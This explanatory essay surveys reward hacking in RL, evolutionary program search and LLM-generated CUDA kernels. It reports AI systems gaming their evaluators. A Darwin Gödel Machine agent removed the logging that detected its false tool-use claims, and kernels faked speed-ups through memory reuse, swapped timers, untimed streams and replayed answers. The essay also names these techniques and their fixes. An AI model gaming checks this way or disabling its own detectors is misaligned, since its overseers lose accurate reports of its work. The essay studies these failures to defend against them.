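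### Reinforcing what the agent has done

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives a reason to expect policy gradients to miss some high-scoring behaviour. They reinforce what the agent has done and do not search for whatever would have scored highest. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, and training strengthens the computations that get rubbish into the bin. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself, but if it has never done so in training, no reward has reinforced that behaviour.

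Turner contrasts this with *value iteration*, an algorithm that repeatedly passes the estimated value of each state back to the states that lead to it. A huge reward anywhere eventually affects the action chosen in every state from which the agent can reach it. This guarantee depends on covering all the relevant states, which a real agent can't do by trial and error. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't learn a model of the environment for planning.

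Turner's main conclusion is about what a trained policy aims at. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The CoastRunners boat need not be one, since it could have learned a routine for hitting targets without learning to seek reward itself. His argument therefore does not predict that policy gradients will avoid exploits like the lagoon. Once the boat wanders in and hits some targets, the update reinforces what it did there.

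Black-box optimisers and gradient-based RL can both reinforce a behaviour only after it has occurred. ES learns only from perturbations it has tested, and PBT can spread cooperation only after some learner has cooperated. If no ES copy ever presses the robot's reward button, ES updates won't favour pressing it any more than PPO updates would.

Population-based training (PBT) selects whole policies, so it can favour effects that the inner reward leaves out. But a policy gradient method would also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if its objective included the next step's reward.

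Turner considers the objection that training selects agents with high reward. He replies that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded goal is the only red object, for example, training also selects agents that go to red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing organisms that pursue genetic fitness as their goal. His reply applies as much to an outer black-box search as to a policy gradient. It also does not rule out exploits, because the boat can score points by circling in the lagoon without finishing the race, and selection by points then favours circling regardless of what goal the boat has learned.

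*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* makes a narrower version of Turner's claim, that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. The title refers to a further outer loop, in which researchers compare methods by score and develop the ones that do best.

Whether a reward error matters also depends on which outputs the policy gradient reinforces. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse which outputs gain probability during training and classify reward errors by their effects. They argue that incorrect rewards are not always harmful. Two proxies with the same number of errors could therefore lead to very different results under the same optimiser.

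### Tuning a cheetah until the simulator failed

*On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which automatic tuning led to an exploit. The researchers tuned PETS, which trains neural networks to predict how a simulated body will move. At each step, PETS uses a black-box search to find a sequence of actions with a high predicted reward. Turner's argument about model-free policy gradients does not cover PETS, because PETS does search for the actions that score highest under its model.

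One of the tasks was to make the half-cheetah run as fast as possible. Automatic tuning gave PETS about ten times the return it reached with settings chosen by a human expert. Some tuned agents learned to cartwheel continuously, which was much faster than running. In some runs, the speed grew until MuJoCo failed with a numerical overflow.

Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* that MuJoCo's log contained a warning that the simulation was unstable. They did not repair the fault for the experiment, and they stopped plotting a learning curve once a third of the population had crashed. They presented the result partly as a success, because it showed how much performance had been concealed by poor settings. The cartwheel does what the reward asks for, and a designer who cared only about speed might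 accept it, but the unlimited speed comes from a fault in the simulator.

Tuning made the inner method strong enough to reach a solution that it had previously missed. It did not introduce a new incentive, because PETS already rewarded speed. The outer loop had a different role in the prisoner's dilemma, where selection overcame an inner update that worked against cooperation.

Whether the agents learned to cartwheel depended on the tuning method. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the planner's settings with PBT, some of the five best agents cartwheeled. A version of PBT that returned to an earlier checkpoint after a large drop in performance mostly produced ordinary fast runners, with scores of around 10,000. They argue that an agent has to stumble and fall before it can learn to cartwheel, and that backtracking replaced stumbling agents with steadier ones. The same rule would also have kept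 agents from finding any intended solution that required an initial drop in score.

PBT's results also depended on copying weights and data between agents. PETS learns from a record of past movement, and when PBT copied a successful agent without this record, performance fell by 25 percent when tuning the planner's settings and 75 percent when tuning the model's. The schedules of settings PBT found also failed to transfer to new runs of the same task. A lucky agent's experience can therefore matter as much as its settings, so reusing the settings alone may not reproduce an exploit.

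PBT can also stall. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022) reports that agents controlling Hopper, a one-legged MuJoCo body, often learned only to stand up, which earned the reward for surviving but not for moving. Humanoids often settled on a gait that did not use the knee joint. Copying less often at the start helped because it gave agents more time to explore before selection favoured whichever had improved fastest. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, frequent copying encouraged cooperation.

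### Programs written by language models

In evolutionary program search, the outer loop selects code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and repeatedly uses a language model to modify some of the better ones. A fixed evaluator, usually written by the user, runs each new program and scores it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems.

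The language model was often asked to write a program that searches for a mathematical object, rather than to produce the object itself. A program might run for 100 seconds and receive the score of the best object it found. One slow request to the language model could then lead to millions of quick trials. This works well for finding good constructions, but it also gives the program many chances to find an object that the evaluator scores wrongly.

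Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the set-up. One source was a verifier that checked a condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, at only a limited number of points. Suppose a function must never be negative and the verifier tests it at every multiple of 0.1. The function

$$f(x) = x(x-0.1)$$

passes, because it is zero at 0 and 0.1 and positive at the other test points. But at 0.05 it equals −0.0025. Multiplying the function by a million makes the dip a million times deeper, and it still passes. Testing more points makes the gaps smaller without closing them. Another source was the use of cheap language models whose answers were unreliable.

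The team's search also stalled at times, and it was sometimes drawn towards stable but trivial solutions. Changing the score could help. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, a score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster progress. Counting the pairs that touched would have given no credit for bringing two cylinders closer together.

Georgiev and colleagues recommend carefully designed evaluators but do not report how often they saw cheating. They checked some results independently of the evolutionary score. For one construction, the AI system Deep Think wrote a proof, and another, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaProof could not handle harder proofs in four and five dimensions, so the team checked those by hand.

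*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses a different independent check. AlphaEvolve modified an optimisation program to lower a bound on the exponent that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so an apparent improvement could be a rounding error. The researchers converted the final solution to exact fractions and recalculated the bound, rounding every logarithm in the direction that kept the bound valid. This prevents numerical errors from producing a false final result, though the search could still waste time on false improvements.

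An optimiser can also evolve the evaluator itself. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up a verifier for a problem about dividing networks into groups. A verifier could run faster by giving wrong answers, so they tested candidates on artificial examples and had a separate language model judge whether the code was correct. The final verifier was 10,000 times faster on networks of 14 nodes. But for larger examples, earlier evolved verifiers supplied the answers treated as correct, so an error that survived the first checks could carry over to later ones.

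A loophole can come from information that the designer supplied by accident, so the designer has to check the inputs as well as the score. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a function that measures progress in a geometric procedure. In the first few runs, candidates used signals that increased with time, such as the number of certain geometric objects created so far. A function that depends only on such a counter can appear to measure steady progress even if the geometry isn't getting simpler. Removing the counters from the function's input would close this loophole.

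Turner's point about untried behaviour is less reassuring for this kind of search. Random changes to a program would rarely produce a working trick for deceiving an evaluator, but a language model has learned from a great deal of code and can write one in a single attempt. Better proposals make both intended solutions and exploits easier to find. Turner notes that starting from a pretrained language model changes the analysis in ways he had not worked out.

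### An agent that edited its own evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves programs that use a language model to write code. It keeps an archive of these agents, selects some as parents and lets them modify their own code (*Darwin Godel Machine*, 2025). The agents cannot change the archive or the rule for selecting parents, but this does not necessarily protect the evidence used to score them.

In one experiment, researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, for example to run a test. They detected false claims using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent scored well by removing the code that recorded the markers, which disabled the check without solving the problem. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the agent's changes. The check failed because it relied on logging that the agent could edit, so a sound repair would record tool use outside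 the agent's code.

### False speed-ups in GPU programs

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large speed-ups from the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that used language models to write *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors. People outside the company tested the published kernels and found that some of the claimed speed-ups were false. Sakana AI acknowledged that the search had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company then began strengthening the evaluation.

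The evaluation drew on KernelBench, a benchmark in which the task is to write a faster version of a given program that produces the same output. *Kevin* (2025), which used gradient-based reinforcement learning to train a language model on KernelBench, describes a memory fault in the benchmark that shows how such an exploit can work. The evaluator ran the reference program first, and the candidate program could then reuse the memory that still held the correct answer. A candidate that computed only part of the output could therefore pass. The fix was to run the candidate first.

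*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), the follow-up to the AI CUDA Engineer, introduced a stricter evaluator called robust-kbench. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), the evaluator was meant to address false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times in kernels that passed KernelBench. These kernels stored the answers for particular inputs, skipped operations that the test didn't need, or made assumptions about the weights. Testing on inputs that the search has not used can expose stored answers.

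The follow-up also reports that its evolutionary system outperformed the Kevin model on 200 KernelBench tasks. This is one of the few comparisons of evolutionary search and gradient-based training on the same benchmark. But it measures performance on tasks with known loopholes, so it can't show which method exploits them more often.

Gradient-based training also found loopholes in KernelBench. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports an apparent 18-fold speed-up from a model trained by reinforcement learning. The model's kernels moved work to additional *streams*, which are separate queues of operations on the graphics processor. This distorted the timing measurements but did not make the computation faster. The researchers warn that detecting such exploits often requires careful human inspection.

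*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) gives something that most accounts lack, the share of attempts that were exploits. Its evaluator combined checks during execution with a language model's inspection of the code. It rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5 percent of all submissions from the AI agents. The most common exploits were:

| Exploit | Kernels | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less numerical precision than required | 259 | 6.4% |
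| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to streams that the timer did not record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving correct answers and replaying them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

The true share could be higher, since the evaluator counted only the exploits it detected, or lower if it rejected some legitimate kernels. The third exploit in the table is essentially the one CUDA-L1 found by gradient-based training. An evaluator that waits for every stream to finish before stopping the timer would block this exploit for both types of optimiser.
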